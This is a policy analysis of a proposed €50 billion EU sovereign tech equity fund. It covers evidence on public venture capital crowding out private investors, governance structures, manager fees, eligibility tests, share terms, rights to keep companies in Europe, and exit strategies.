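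*Crowding out private equity* (Cumming and MacIntosh, 2006) analysed Canadian data for 1977 to 2001, taking account of the stock market, interest rates and economic growth. It concluded that the subsidised funds had displaced so much private money that Canada's total pool of venture capital shrank. This can happen because private investors who expect subsidised rivals to push up prices also expect lower returns on every deal, including those they win. They may then withdraw more money than the subsidised funds add. *A Drop in an Empty Pond* (Cumming, Johan and MacIntosh, 2016) reports very similar results from a rerun with data to 2011. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) also found signs of crowding out in Canada but called its evidence suggestive.

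The Canadian case is a warning about subsidised investors competing with private funds, rather than public investment in general. Cumming and colleagues even describe later Canadian programmes, which put public money into privately managed funds, as far too small. STEF would resemble the labour-sponsored funds if protection from losses let its investors outbid others. It would resemble them less if its investors had the same terms as others, although €50 billion could push up prices under any terms.

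Cause and effect are hard to separate in this research. *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 755 public programmes around the world. VoxEU's summary of the work, *The government as an (effective) venture capitalist*, reports that private venture capital in a country's industry tended to grow before public programmes for that industry appeared. Markets may therefore have plenty of both public and private money because governments follow private investors, which weakens the market-level result in the 2015 study. Public funds can also grow for budgetary reasons. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the rapid growth of China's government funds since 2014 to a reform of the country's budget law.

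The broadest recent study is less encouraging for STEF. *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?* (Andonov, Li and Smeets, 2025) covers 344 public institutions, including the European Investment Fund, and 33,106 deals they financed between 1995 and 2021. The study matched companies backed by these institutions with similar ones backed by conventional investors and compared their growth before and after the investment. The two groups grew at similar rates, but the publicly backed companies later attracted fewer conventional investors and more public ones. In developed economies, they also took longer to list on a stock market or be sold.

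Andonov and colleagues found that the institutions' 2,501 direct investments attracted more commercial money afterwards and did not have worse exits. STEF would also buy stakes directly. When institutions took larger stakes in venture funds, however, exits were weaker and there were fewer later investments. They caution that matching cannot rule out hidden differences between companies, so public investors may have chosen companies that private investors already found less attractive.

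The OECD study *What is the role of government venture capital for innovation-driven entrepreneurship?* found that companies with public venture money were riskier, raised less follow-on funding and produced less innovation than companies with private backers. These gaps were much smaller when public and private funds invested together. Private partners may have improved the companies or picked better ones. In either case, a significant private investment on the same terms as the public fund is a useful sign of quality.

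None of these studies tests investments of €500 million by a fund of STEF's size, but together they support a moderate public share in each funding round, independent private investors, and caution about investing where private money is plentiful. The last point applies especially to AI, which accounted for more than half of worldwide venture investment in the second half of 2025, according to the OECD. STEF has less reason to invest in an AI company with several private offers than in a quantum company with none.

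### Buying the asset or relying on private money

Gupta proposes that the EU should buy assets or guarantee markets rather than rely on private money. He bases this rule on a handful of cases. He cites as successes a two-hundredfold increase in battery capacity and the supercomputers bought through EuroHPC, the EU's joint computing programme, and he cites as failures chips, hydrogen and the 2018 plan for AI investment. If he is right, STEF will need more than better investor terms to meet its target.

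The comparison is partly unfair. A buyer who pays for a supercomputer can be fairly sure of getting one, but Europe's share of the world chip market also depends on how fast factories grow in Asia and America. The EU could have paid for every planned European chip plant and still missed its target of doubling that share.

Batteries fit the argument poorly. This success also depended on private companies, mostly Asian manufacturers, which built the capacity. Gupta can reply that they came because Europe offered a market, which supports his point about demand. But STEF is supposed to keep critical companies in European hands, so growth led by Asian manufacturers would count as a failure by that standard.

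The chip industry also shows that promises of large sums of public money do not guarantee that a project will go ahead. Intel abandoned its planned factory in Magdeburg although Germany had promised it almost €9.9 billion. France's Tibi initiative, by contrast, raised billions from private institutions, though some might have invested anyway.

Gupta's rule is a useful warning but not a tested law, because it rests on only a few cases, chosen after their results were known. It is most defensible in a narrower form: the EU can deliver what it pays for, but it cannot count on private money that nobody has committed.

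STEF could act on that warning by asking private investors for money one company at a time. Finland's TESI and Germany's Coparion invest public money directly in companies, but only alongside private investors. Britain's Angel Co-Fund also does this, investing on equal terms with the individual investors who find and lead the deals, according to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*. If STEF had €15 billion of public money and supplied 30% of each funding round, private investors would add €35 billion and companies would still receive €50 billion.

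Private investors could then judge each company separately and would not have to tie up money in STEF for ten years or more. But they could also stay away during a downturn, when companies need capital most. To guard against that, the public investor could temporarily have the right to supply a larger part of a round if at least one independent investor pays the same price.

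## Choosing the fund's structure and manager

Nobody has announced who would own STEF, manage it or choose its investments. The fullest official description of such a fund is in the European Commission's June communication on technological sovereignty, published five months before STEF was announced. In it, the Commission proposed studying an "asset management mechanism" to hold shares in critical technology companies. The communication doesn't name STEF, and plans may have changed since, but the technologies and the emphasis on large tickets match STEF's.

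The mechanism would invest on market terms alongside private investors, mainly in companies larger than scale-ups and particularly in technology infrastructure. It could also put money into existing EU instruments. Public capital would go in once, at the start, and the proceeds of successful investments would pay for new ones. The Commission also raised the possibility of borrowing and admitting retail investors.

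An ordinary private equity fund closes after about ten years and pays everything out to its investors. If it sells a €500 million stake for €1.5 billion, they receive the €1.5 billion. A permanent fund can keep the money and buy three more €500 million stakes, but its private investors then need another way to get their cash back. Borrowing adds risk. If STEF bought €50 billion of shares with €40 billion of capital and €10 billion of loans, a 20% fall in their value would wipe out 25% of the capital.

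The June text also suggests the mechanism could become an "implementing partner" of InvestEU, one of the institutions the Commission entrusts with the programme's guarantee. Partners must first pass an assessment of their accounts and internal controls. This points to a new institution with its own staff, although the Commission said it would consult governments and the EIB Group before deciding.

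### Five possible structures

A new fund that invests directly would belong to the EU, the EIB Group, governments and private investors, in proportion to what each paid in. Its board would set the investment policy, and a hired manager or the fund's own staff would choose the companies. This structure fits STEF's purpose best but takes the longest to set up, because the founders have to negotiate every rule.

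A compartment is a separate pool of money inside an existing fund, with its own investors, accounts and manager. Investors in one compartment do not normally bear losses in another. The Scaleup Europe Fund is a compartment of the European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund. STEF could reuse that legal framework, but the Commission built it for a research programme, and governments that contribute billions may want more control than it gives them.

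A fund of funds buys shares in private funds, whose managers then choose the companies. It can make its first commitments within months, but the money may take years to reach companies. It would also struggle to provide larger investments, because even a €5 billion private fund that puts 5% of its capital into each company invests only €250 million at a time, less than the Scaleup Europe Fund already can.

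Under an EIB-run mandate, the EU or governments would supply money or a guarantee, and the bank would make the investments. The EIB's board of directors, which has one member nominated by each EU country and one by the Commission, approves the bank's own financing. If the Commission objects to an operation, the other directors can approve it only unanimously. The bank provides equity mainly by investing in funds or alongside them, according to the European Investment Bank's *Equity*, so it has little experience of the work STEF would do. But the political climate is favourable, since the finance ministers who act as the bank's governors endorsed a greater appetite for risk in June, according to the European Investment Bank's *EU Finance Ministers back EIB Group strategy* (2026). The fund that CEPS proposed within InvestEU could work in a similar way.

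In a platform of national funds, each country would keep its own money and make its own decision on each investment, but the countries would share research and standard contracts. Countries without a strong national fund would have little to offer their companies. Pooling the money is harder than sharing research. In 2010, the EIB and five national promotional banks founded the Marguerite Fund for infrastructure with a target of €1.5 billion, but it raised only €710 million.

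The starting times in the table are estimates of the time from a political decision to the first purchase. They assume that the money is available, so any wait for the EU budget would add to them.

| Structure | Owner | Who chooses the companies | Time to first purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direct fund | All contributors, by amount paid in | Hired manager or own staff | 18 to 24 months |
| Compartment of an existing fund | The compartment's investors | Manager appointed by the existing fund's board | About a year |
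| Fund of funds | Contributors to the top fund | Managers of the private funds | 6 to 12 months to commit, longer to reach companies |
| EIB-run mandate | The EIB Group or those who give the mandate | EIB Group staff and boards | 6 to 12 months, longer for very large direct stakes |
| Platform of national funds | Each country separately | Each national fund | A few months for single deals |

A compartment is the best choice for a first version of a few billion euros, especially if most of the public money comes from the EU budget. If governments supply much of the capital, they will probably insist on a new fund in which they can vote. Copying the Scaleup Europe Fund's contracts would then save some time.

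### The European Innovation Council Fund

The Commission set up the EIC Fund in Luxembourg in June 2020 to buy stakes in young technology companies, usually together with a grant. The EU had not invested directly in start-ups this way before. The fund made its first purchases in January 2021, during the programme's pilot phase.

The fund stalled when the full programme began. In October 2021, the EIC selected 65 companies for up to €363 million in grants and equity. The Commission could pay the grants, but the equity was delayed by about a year because the Commission had not settled who would decide on share purchases and manage the stakes. A promised investment that does not arrive can be worse than a refusal for a company with a few months of cash left, since other investors may wait to see what happens.

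The Commission's leadership did not want officials to take investment decisions for which the Commission might be liable, and preferred an outside manager. Critics in the European Parliament feared that an outside manager or the EIB would turn down the risky companies that the EIC existed to support. Both concerns were reasonable, because officials have little experience of negotiating share purchases, and a manager who can reject any company also decides how much risk the programme takes.

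In 2022, the Commission appointed Alter Domus, a fund administration company, as external manager, with the EIB as investment adviser. The EIC's expert juries continued to select companies, but the manager took over the final decision to invest. Investments resumed that autumn. In November, Parliament still wanted the Commission to examine whether the EIC should become a separate EU body.

STEF could repeat this problem through the Quantum Act's "strategic project" status. A company with this status might reasonably expect an investment, but an independent manager could refuse it. The rules should state that the status allows a company to apply but does not guarantee an investment.

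### The Scaleup Europe Fund

The Scaleup Europe Fund avoids selecting companies twice. According to the European Innovation Council (EIC), EQT finds the companies and decides which to invest in, and companies that already have EIC support receive no preference. The Commission and the other investors sit on the fund's governance bodies but do not direct individual investments. They influence the portfolio through investment guidelines that EQT must follow.

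Ursula von der Leyen announced the fund in September 2025. The call for managers closed on 3 February 2026, and the EIC Fund's board confirmed EQT on 18 May. The board cited EQT's record in technology investing, its European roots and its ability to raise more private capital. Digi.no's *EQT-topp skal lede nytt EU-fond* reports that Christian Sinding, a former head of EQT, would lead the investment committee. Private Equity Wire's *EQT to manage EU's €5bn Scaleup Fund* names Ted Persson, an EQT partner, as the proposed co-head of the advisory team. The legal work ended on 4 August, almost 11 months after the announcement, although the fund used an existing legal framework and money from the current research budget.

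The founding investors besides the Commission are:

- Novo Holdings and the state-owned fund EIFO, from Denmark
- CriteriaCaixa and Santander, through Mouro Capital, from Spain
- Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo, Intesa Sanpaolo and Fondazione Cariplo, from Italy
- the asset manager APG, for the Dutch pension fund ABP
- Wallenberg Investments, from Sweden
- the German insurer Allianz.

The Commission's €1 billion is the only contribution with a published amount. In October 2025, PE Insights reported that the fund had "secured" €3 billion from other investors. These cannot have been binding commitments, because the investors' boards were still considering them in 2026. The 53 billion Norwegian kroner (roughly €5 billion) that Digi.no described as already in the fund is its target. When the European Commission announced the fund's legal completion, it said fundraising towards €5 billion would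 continue. The total is therefore between €1 billion and €5 billion, and about €4 billion if the investors kept to what they had discussed in 2025.

### What the first investment shows

The fund announced its first investment on 5 August, one day after its legal completion. *EQT's Scaleup Europe fund makes first investment* (2026), a press release, describes the fund as co-leading a €1 billion funding round in ICEYE. Stanciuc dates the first investments to the autumn, which may be when the purchase was completed. Reports also name the spacecraft developer The Exploration Company and Mistral AI as investments, but the evidence for those two is much weaker, so they are best treated as unconfirmed.

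ICEYE had announced what appears to be the same round in June, before the fund could legally invest. The company's statement, reproduced in Russia Herald's *ICEYE Leads a New Era of Sovereign Intelligence from Space*, names the American firm General Atlantic as the lead investor and doesn't mention the Scaleup Europe Fund. The other investors included Nokia, the Qatar Investment Authority and two Finnish state-owned investors, Solidium and Tesi. The fund may have joined later, at a price others had already negotiated.

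Only €450 million of the round was new capital for ICEYE, according to Evertiq's *ICEYE raises over €1 billion, valuation surpasses €10 billion* (2026). The rest, more than €550 million, went to selling shareholders. Neither the size of the fund's stake nor its split between new and existing shares is public. At a valuation of €10 billion, the fund's maximum investment of €300 million would buy 3% of the company, too little to keep it in Europe by votes alone.

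ICEYE was also an unusually safe choice. It had revenue of more than €250 million in 2025, was profitable and had signed contracts worth over €1.5 billion. The investment may earn a good return, and it gives European investors a larger share of a company that supplies satellites to seven European governments. But it is weak evidence that the fund closes a financing gap, because ICEYE had already attracted investors from three continents.

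Delay may have been expensive, because ICEYE's valuation rose from €2.4 billion to more than €10 billion within six months, according to Staunstrup (2026), in *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*. At the earlier valuation, €300 million would have bought 12.5% of the company in existing shares. Nobody could have known the price would quadruple, but a public investor that needs a year to set itself up cannot take such an opportunity.

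### The European Tech Champions Initiative

The European Tech Champions Initiative is the main European example of a fund of funds for large technology companies. Germany, France and Spain each committed €1 billion in February 2023. The EIB Group added €500 million, Italy €150 million and Belgium €100 million. The European Investment Fund manages the money and invests it in large private growth funds.

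According to Stanciuc, the EIB Group reports that these funds now hold 15 "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. The managers therefore have access to successful companies, but it is unclear how many succeeded because of the initiative. Some may have reached that value before the funds invested, and others could have raised the money elsewhere. A better measure would be how many funds became large enough to lead funding rounds that they previously could not.

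In this structure, public investors have little influence over the companies. If the initiative supplies €200 million of a €1 billion fund, and that fund owns 10% of a company, the initiative's indirect stake is 2%. The private manager casts the votes for the whole 10%. This protects the company from political interference, but the governments paying for the initiative cannot stop the company from moving to the United States.

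The EIB Group launched the second round in July 2026, according to the European Investment Bank's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026). Paperjam's *Tech Champions* reports a contribution of €50 million from Luxembourg and a figure of just over €2.17 billion for the second round. The €80 billion in the EIB's title is about 37 times that figure, so the two must measure different things. Luxembourg's modest contribution shows an advantage of this structure, since a small country can take part without having to finance a whole investment.

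### What a manager would cost

Private equity managers usually receive an annual fee and a share of the profits, known as carried interest. A common arrangement is a fee of 2% of commitments a year and, once investors have earned a minimum return of about 8% a year, 20% of the profits. Very large funds tend to pay a lower percentage as the annual fee. The Commission's announcements about the Scaleup Europe Fund do not give EQT's terms.

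A 1% fee on €50 billion is €500 million a year, the price of a whole stake in one company. Over ten years it adds up to €5 billion, a tenth of the fund.

The cost depends heavily on what the percentage applies to. If it applies to commitments, STEF pays €500 million in the first year, when it may have bought only a few stakes. If it applies to money already invested, and the fund invests €50 billion evenly over seven years, the fee starts at about €71 million and reaches €500 million in the seventh year. The seven-year total is then €2 billion instead of €3.5 billion. But a manager paid on invested money earns more by buying quickly and selling late.

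Managing ten times as much money doesn't take ten times as many people if the fund takes larger stakes, so the fee rate should fall as the fund grows. A team of 200 that costs €300,000 per person needs €60 million a year, before outside lawyers and advisers. For example, a fee of 1% on the first €5 billion, 0.5% on the next €15 billion and 0.25% on the last €30 billion comes to €200 million a year.

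Carried interest could cost more than the annual fee. Suppose investors pay in the whole €50 billion at the start and the fund is worth €75 billion after ten years. With no minimum return, a manager entitled to 20% of the profit receives €5 billion. With a minimum return of 8% a year, the manager receives nothing, because the fund would first have to reach about €108 billion. If the fund instead reaches €125 billion, the usual terms give the manager 20% of the entire profit, or €15 billion. Governments would find that payment hard to defend, even after an excellent result, and should agree on a ceiling before they choose the manager.

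A fund of funds pays two layers of management fees. If the top fund charged 0.5% and the funds below it charged 2%, managing €50 billion would cost €1.25 billion a year, plus carried interest for the private managers. Using the EIB or STEF's own staff would be cheaper because they would probably receive salaries and limited bonuses instead of carried interest. But a public institution that pays far less than private firms may lose its best negotiators to the investors they bargain with.

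### Finding a manager for €50 billion

No European firm has managed a fund of this size. CVC's ninth buyout fund, the largest private equity fund ever raised when it closed in 2023, had €26 billion. It buys whole companies with established profits, which is a different business from taking minority stakes in quantum or AI companies. If STEF also finances technology infrastructure, as the June communication suggests, it will need people who can assess a data centre's construction costs and customers.

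The Commission could divide the money among several managers, for example five with €10 billion each. It could then compare their results and give later money to the better ones. But each manager would have to make smaller investments. If no investment may exceed 5% of a fund, the limit would be €500 million, compared with €2.5 billion for a single €50 billion fund. Starting with one or two managers and a few billion euros would let the Commission decide later whether to use several.

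Any large private manager will have conflicts of interest. EQT runs other funds that invest in technology companies, and it could ask a public fund to buy into a company that one of them already owns. A high price would benefit that fund's investors at the public fund's expense. Ownership links can also create conflicts. Investor AB, the Wallenberg family's listed holding company, helped found EQT in 1994 and is one of its largest shareholders, while Wallenberg Investments is a founding investor in the Scaleup Europe Fund. These links are not evidence of wrongdoing, but investors with ties to a manager should not vote on its fees, its replacement or purchases from its other funds.

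### Independence and political steering

The European Innovation Council promises that an independent manager will make the Scaleup Europe Fund's decisions on commercial grounds, but it also expects the fund to reduce foreign control and keep companies from moving away. These aims can conflict, though they did not in the case of ICEYE, which was attractive on both counts.

A harder case would be a choice between a chip design company with an expected return of 12% a year and a quantum company that governments consider essential, with an expected return of 4%. After ten years, a €500 million investment would be worth about €1.55 billion in the first company and €740 million in the second. Choosing the quantum company would cost the fund about €810 million. Private investors with a 65% stake in the fund would bear about €530 million of that for a benefit that goes mostly to the public.

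A purely commercial manager would choose the chip company, and governments could fairly ask why they had set up a sovereignty fund. If ministers could order the other choice, private investors would demand compensation or decline to invest. STEF could avoid this conflict by keeping a separate compartment, funded only with public money, for strategic investments that the commercial manager rejects. With 10% of a €50 billion fund, the compartment could make ten investments of €500 million. Governments would have to request each investment in writing and publish the reasons and the expected cost.

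National quotas are a different kind of steering and harder to justify. A fund that makes 60 large investments cannot divide them fairly among 27 countries. If each country's share matched its part of EU output, a country would need about €300 billion of annual output to qualify for one investment. Roughly half the member states fall below that level, including Finland, home to ICEYE and the quantum computer maker IQM. A quota would therefore exclude some of the strongest candidates or force the fund to make smaller investments. Governments could instead require the manager to look for companies in every country and report where it found them, without requiring it to invest in them.

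To protect the manager's independence, the founding agreement should keep ministers and serving officials off the investment committee, and the investors should agree on the guidelines before fundraising. Changing these guidelines should require a large majority, including most of the private investors. The manager should have a fixed term, so that a government cannot threaten dismissal over one unpopular decision.

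The public side needs protection from the manager as well. Investors should be able to replace the manager by a qualified majority if it performs poorly, and to suspend new purchases if its key people leave. The European Court of Auditors should have access to the investment files. It would be reasonable to give the Commission a narrow veto on security grounds, for example if a co-investor has links to a hostile government, as long as the Commission cannot order purchases.

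Outsiders could spot some signs of trouble. If ministers announce investments before the fund does, or if money flows to countries in almost the same proportions as they contributed, politics is probably influencing the choices. Frequent departures from the investment committee would also be worrying. Excessive caution is harder to recognise, but a portfolio of mostly profitable companies with several other funding offers would suggest that the manager is protecting its record and leaving the financing gap open.

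### If the Scaleup Europe Fund grows to €25 billion

The main public argument for STEF would weaken if the Scaleup Europe Fund grew as the Commission hopes. That fund's present limit of €300 million per company is 6% of its target size. At the same percentage, a €25 billion fund could invest €1.5 billion in one company, and so make the larger investments that STEF is meant to provide.

The two funds could bid against each other with EU money. Suppose a quantum company wants to raise €600 million. The Scaleup Europe Fund values it at €2.4 billion before the investment and would receive 20% of the shares. STEF, wanting to make its first large purchase, offers a valuation of €3 billion and receives only 16.7%. The founders give up fewer shares, and the EU, which invests in both funds, gets a smaller stake for the same money.

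Cooperation between the funds can also create problems. If the Scaleup Europe Fund invests early and STEF finances the next round, STEF can make the smaller fund look successful by paying a high price. If STEF pays €500 million for a stake that cost the smaller fund €200 million, EQT could earn up to €60 million, or 20% of the €300 million profit, and taxpayers would fund much of the purchase price. An independent investor should set the price in every transaction that involves both funds.

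The June communication also allows the new mechanism to put money into existing EU instruments. STEF could supply the €20 billion that the Scaleup Europe Fund needs to reach €25 billion. This would be quick, but it would use 40% of STEF's target, give EQT control of the investments without a new competition and add a second layer of costs.

A minimum investment for STEF would separate the funds more simply. If STEF invested at least €500 million per company and the Scaleup Europe Fund kept its present limit, they would rarely compete, and could share a round when a company needed an amount in between. The Commission would then have to give up on a much larger Scaleup Europe Fund, or at least on much larger investments by that fund. If it wants both funds to grow without such a limit, it would do better to merge them under one board that decides which may bid for each company.

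## Buying, holding and selling the stakes

STEF's manager will need rules for choosing companies, paying for shares, holding them and eventually selling them, but the Commission has published none. It has said the fund would provide "equity and similar types of financing" for technologies essential to the EU's sovereignty and economic security, according to EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026). Unnamed officials want the fund to take larger, riskier and longer-term stakes than existing EU schemes do. Private funds and other public investors offer possible models for the remaining rules.

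### Which companies count as European

A company's registered office, owners and engineers may all be in different places. Eligibility for the Scaleup Europe Fund depends mainly on location. According to the European Innovation Council, the fund is open to companies that are in the EU or in countries associated with the relevant part of the Horizon Europe research programme, and to companies that intend to move there. A company whose founder took it to California could therefore qualify if it planned to return. If STEF adopted this rule, it could pay relocating companies in stages, for example €300 million on signing and €700 million once the head office and main laboratory had moved.

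The Quantum Act sets a stricter test for public contracts. Stanciuc reports that a company counts as EU-controlled only if no government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it, so the European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would fail. The Commission has not said that STEF would apply this test.

The table applies three possible tests to hypothetical companies.

| Company | Office in the EU | No control from outside the EU | Most engineers in the EU |
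|---|---|---|---|
| Paris company whose French founders hold most votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Munich subsidiary of an American group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helsinki company under a Delaware holding company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amsterdam company with its main laboratory in California | Yes | Yes | No |

The Helsinki company is the hardest case because its founders may be Finnish and may have added the American holding company only to attract American investors. Foreign investors led most of the EU scale-up deals in the EIB's study, so many of STEF's best candidates will have foreign owners with strong rights. A sensible rule would test who controls the company after STEF invests and set a deadline for moving the holding company to Europe. The Munich subsidiary should fail this test, because its American parent would keep control of whatever STEF paid for.

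### Which companies count as strategic

*European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* quotes the Quantum Act's phrase "strategic quantum companies and projects". The phrase covers few AI companies if read literally. A company whose AI software corrects errors in quantum computers might qualify, but a developer of language models would need a broader clause or a separate law.

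That clause or law would need its own definition of "strategic", because almost any software company can call itself an AI company. A list of technologies is easy to apply but would admit a company that only resells access to an American model. A better test would be whether European customers would have to depend on a foreign supplier if the company disappeared. A model developer or an AI chip designer could pass that test, but the reseller would fail.

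Imported components are a poor reason for exclusion, since European AI developers train their models largely on American-designed chips. Similarly, under the Quantum Act's procurement rules, a single imported part would not by itself decide whether a bid qualifies, according to GeekRadar.

The word "projects" would also allow STEF to invest in a separate company that builds one data centre. For €1 billion, STEF could own half of that company and have a real say over how the data centre is used, while the same sum would buy less than a tenth of a large AI developer. However, a stake in the data centre company would give STEF no claim on the developer's other profits.

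### Shares, price and the lead investor

Suppose an AI company is worth €10 billion before STEF invests, as Mistral AI was before its round in September 2025. If STEF pays €1 billion for new shares, the company is worth €11 billion and STEF owns 9.1%. If STEF buys existing shares instead, it gets 10%, but the money goes to the sellers rather than to the company. More than half of ICEYE's €1 billion round went to sellers of existing shares. STEF should buy existing shares only for a specific reason, such as replacing a foreign owner who has a veto.

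The type of share matters most if the company does badly. Ordinary shareholders receive a proportional part of the sale price. Preferred shareholders can usually choose either that or their original investment back, paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The table shows what STEF's €1 billion would return if the company had no debts, no later rounds and no other preferred shares.

| Company sells for | Ordinary shares | Preferred shares |
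|---|---|---|
| €5 billion | €455 million | €1 billion |
| €11 billion | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| €20 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion |

Private investors in large rounds normally receive preferred shares. If STEF accepted ordinary shares at the same price, it would be subsidising the other investors. It should insist on the same class of share, which would also make state aid problems less likely. Preferred shares offer limited protection, however, because they usually convert into ordinary ones when a company lists on a stock exchange.

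A convertible instrument is typically a loan that turns into shares at the next funding round, often at a discount. With a 20% discount, a €200 million loan becomes shares worth €250 million. Convertibles are useful when a company needs money before anyone can agree on its value. However, STEF would have no votes until the loan converted, and the company might be unable to raise another round or repay the loan.

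In a large round, a lead investor negotiates the price and main terms, and the others usually accept them. A private lead gives STEF evidence that someone risking their own money considers the price fair. If STEF invested €1 billion in a company valued at €10 billion before the investment, it would get 9.1%. If the company were worth only €8 billion, the same money should buy 11.1%, and overpaying would cost STEF about €500 million if the company later sold for €25 billion.

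The lead investor must be independent as well as private. An investor who already owns 20% of the company gains €400 million on paper if the valuation rises from €8 billion to €10 billion, and might invest another €50 million to achieve that. Industrial investors can also have reasons to pay more than a financial investor would. When ASML led Mistral's 2025 funding round, the two companies also agreed to work together on AI for ASML's machines. STEF should require a lead investor who is new to the company, or whose new investment is large compared with their existing stake.

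### Dilution and money for later rounds

STEF's percentage shrinks whenever the company issues shares to others. If a later round gives new investors 20% of the company, STEF's 9.1% becomes 7.3%. STEF loses voting power, but whether it loses money depends on the price the new investors pay. If they pay €4 billion for their 20%, the company is worth €20 billion and STEF's stake is worth €1.45 billion. If they pay €1.5 billion, the company is worth €7.5 billion and STEF's stake only €545 million.

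To stay at 9.1% in the €4 billion round, STEF would have to buy 9.1% of the new shares for €364 million. A second round twice as large would cost it another €727 million, so maintaining its share of one successful company could double what STEF spends on that stake. The manager cannot do this for every company and should save the reserves for cases where the price is attractive or STEF would otherwise lose an important right.

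The rules must also specify whether a limit on investment per company includes these later payments. The Scaleup Europe Fund's range of €100 million and above includes them, according to the European Innovation Council. If STEF had a limit of €1 billion on the same basis, it could invest only about €730 million at first, because it would need the rest for the €4 billion round.

A 9.1% stake does not normally carry a legal right to a board seat, so STEF would have to negotiate one. A director learns about problems early and can influence the choice of chief executive, but must act in the company's interest even when STEF or a government wants something else. Once the company is listed, a director's inside knowledge can also prevent the fund from selling at certain times. An observer, who attends board meetings without a vote, may be enough where STEF trusts the lead investor.

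### How long to hold

A private fund typically lasts ten years, and its investors can usually extend that once or twice. If STEF had the same ten-year life and invested over the seven years of the next long-term EU budget, its last purchases would have three years left before any extension. That is short for a quantum company that may need a decade to find customers, and a buyer who knows when the fund must sell can offer less for its stake.

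A fund life of 15 or 20 years would solve this, though fewer private investors would join. A permanent fund could hold shares indefinitely if it let investors leave at set dates, for example every five years after the tenth year. It would need cash to pay them and an independent valuation, because investors who leave want a higher price than those who stay. The manager could also sell the remaining stakes to a successor fund, but would then be acting for both buyer and seller.

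Holding a mature company for longer than its prospects justify is expensive. Suppose STEF has a stake worth €2 billion that grows by 5% a year, and the money could earn 12% elsewhere. Keeping the stake for five years would cost the fund about €970 million in lost growth. It is therefore safer if "long-term" means that the fund may hold a stake for many years, not that it must. The manager could be required to justify each stake again after eight years and every three years after that.

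### Keeping a company in Europe

The Commission wants the fund's companies to stay in Europe, and a shareholder has several ways to influence that.

| Tool | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking minority | Mergers and changes to the company's articles | Other shareholders can still sell their shares |
| Contractual veto | Any decision named in the contract | Usually ends when the company lists |
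| Special share | Named decisions, even after a listing | EU law restricts such rights for governments |
| Relocation clause | Moves the company cannot afford to pay for | A rich buyer can pay |
| Investment screening | Foreign purchases that threaten security or public order | A company can move without being sold |

Protecting a company through votes alone would be expensive. German stock corporations generally need three-quarters of the capital represented at a meeting to change their articles, and Finnish companies need two-thirds, so STEF could block a change with just over a quarter of the shares in Germany or a third in Finland. Acquiring a quarter of the €10 billion company through new shares would cost STEF €3.3 billion. A third would cost €5 billion, a tenth of the fund's target. Even then, an American group could buy the other shares one holder at a time.

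A group of European shareholders can share this cost. Solidium assembled a Finnish consortium for ICEYE's June round that included Nokia, Tesi and the pension insurers Ilmarinen and Varma, according to the government announcement *Ministerit Strand ja Puisto tyytyväisiä suomalaisomistuksen vahvistumiseen ICEYE:ssa* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026). The members of such a group could agree to vote together, but if the company is listed, they may then have to bid for all its shares once their combined holding passes a threshold, often 30%.

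The European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund has the closest existing power at EU level. It normally takes minority stakes of 10% to 25%, and its rules allow it to seek a blocking minority where a strategic European interest is at risk. The fund can afford this in small companies, since a 25% stake in a company valued at €30 million before the investment costs €10 million. The fund does not publish its shareholder agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has obtained blocking rights or whether they have ever discouraged a buyer. Its example is therefore weak evidence that such a power would work for STEF.

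Contractual vetoes suit a 9.1% stake better. STEF could require its consent before the company moves its head office, transfers key patents or closes its main laboratory. The contract has to list these decisions separately, because a company can keep its office in Paris while moving its research to Boston. It should also let the company move within the EU, for example from France to Finland, or STEF would divide the single market it is meant to strengthen.

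A special share, often called a golden share, gives its holder a veto regardless of the size of the stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025 when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. US Steel needs government consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or to transfer jobs and production abroad. European governments have less freedom, because the EU's Court of Justice has struck down many golden shares as barriers to the free movement of capital. In 2002, however, it accepted Belgium's special rights in a pipeline company and a gas company, because ministers could object only within fixed deadlines, had to give reasons and were subject to court review.

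A relocation clause can require a company to pay if it leaves, instead of banning the move. For example, the company might have to buy back STEF's shares for the original €1 billion plus 8% a year, which is €1.47 billion after five years. This would deter a company short of cash but would do little to deter a large American buyer.

Public authorities can also stop foreign purchases without owning shares. New EU rules published on 26 June require every member state to screen foreign investment in critical technologies and other sensitive areas. The rules cover EU-based investors ultimately controlled by owners outside the EU, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens screening of foreign investment* (2026). Governments have until about January 2028, 18 months in all, to apply the minimum requirements. Some are also tightening national rules. France did so in August, according to Euronews' *France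 tightens checks on foreign purchases of 'sensitive' firms* (2026), and Finland has consulted on a draft law that would take more account of security of supply, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Puolustusministeri Häkkänen* (2026).

Screening weakens the case for giving STEF a veto over every foreign sale. STEF's contracts can focus on what screening misses, mainly transfers of research, patents and staff that happen without a change in the company's ownership.

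### What control rights cost

A veto lowers the value of everyone's shares if investors expect STEF to use it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the best buyer for the €10 billion company will be foreign and will offer 25% more than the best European one. If STEF always blocked the foreign buyer, the expected sale price would fall by about 9%. Existing shareholders would lose about €900 million, almost as much as STEF is investing. If STEF used the veto against only one foreign buyer in four, the loss would be about €230 million.

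Companies with several offers would probably choose an investor without such a veto. STEF could then end up with the companies nobody else wanted, although its rules were meant to secure the strongest ones. It could pay shareholders a higher price to compensate for the veto, but its private investors would bear part of that cost.

A narrow veto with an expiry date is the better compromise. It could cover only buyers who pose a security concern and transfers of named technologies, and lapse after ten years or when STEF's stake falls below 5%. Governments that want more than this should pay for it separately.

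### Selling the stake

A stock-market listing lets STEF sell gradually and leaves the company independent. Selling can take a long time, because early shareholders usually cannot sell for about six months after the listing and large sales push down the price. If STEF's stake is worth €1.45 billion, €20 million of the company's shares trade each day and STEF sells no more than a tenth of that volume, the sale takes almost three years. STEF can also sell larger blocks to institutional investors at a discount.

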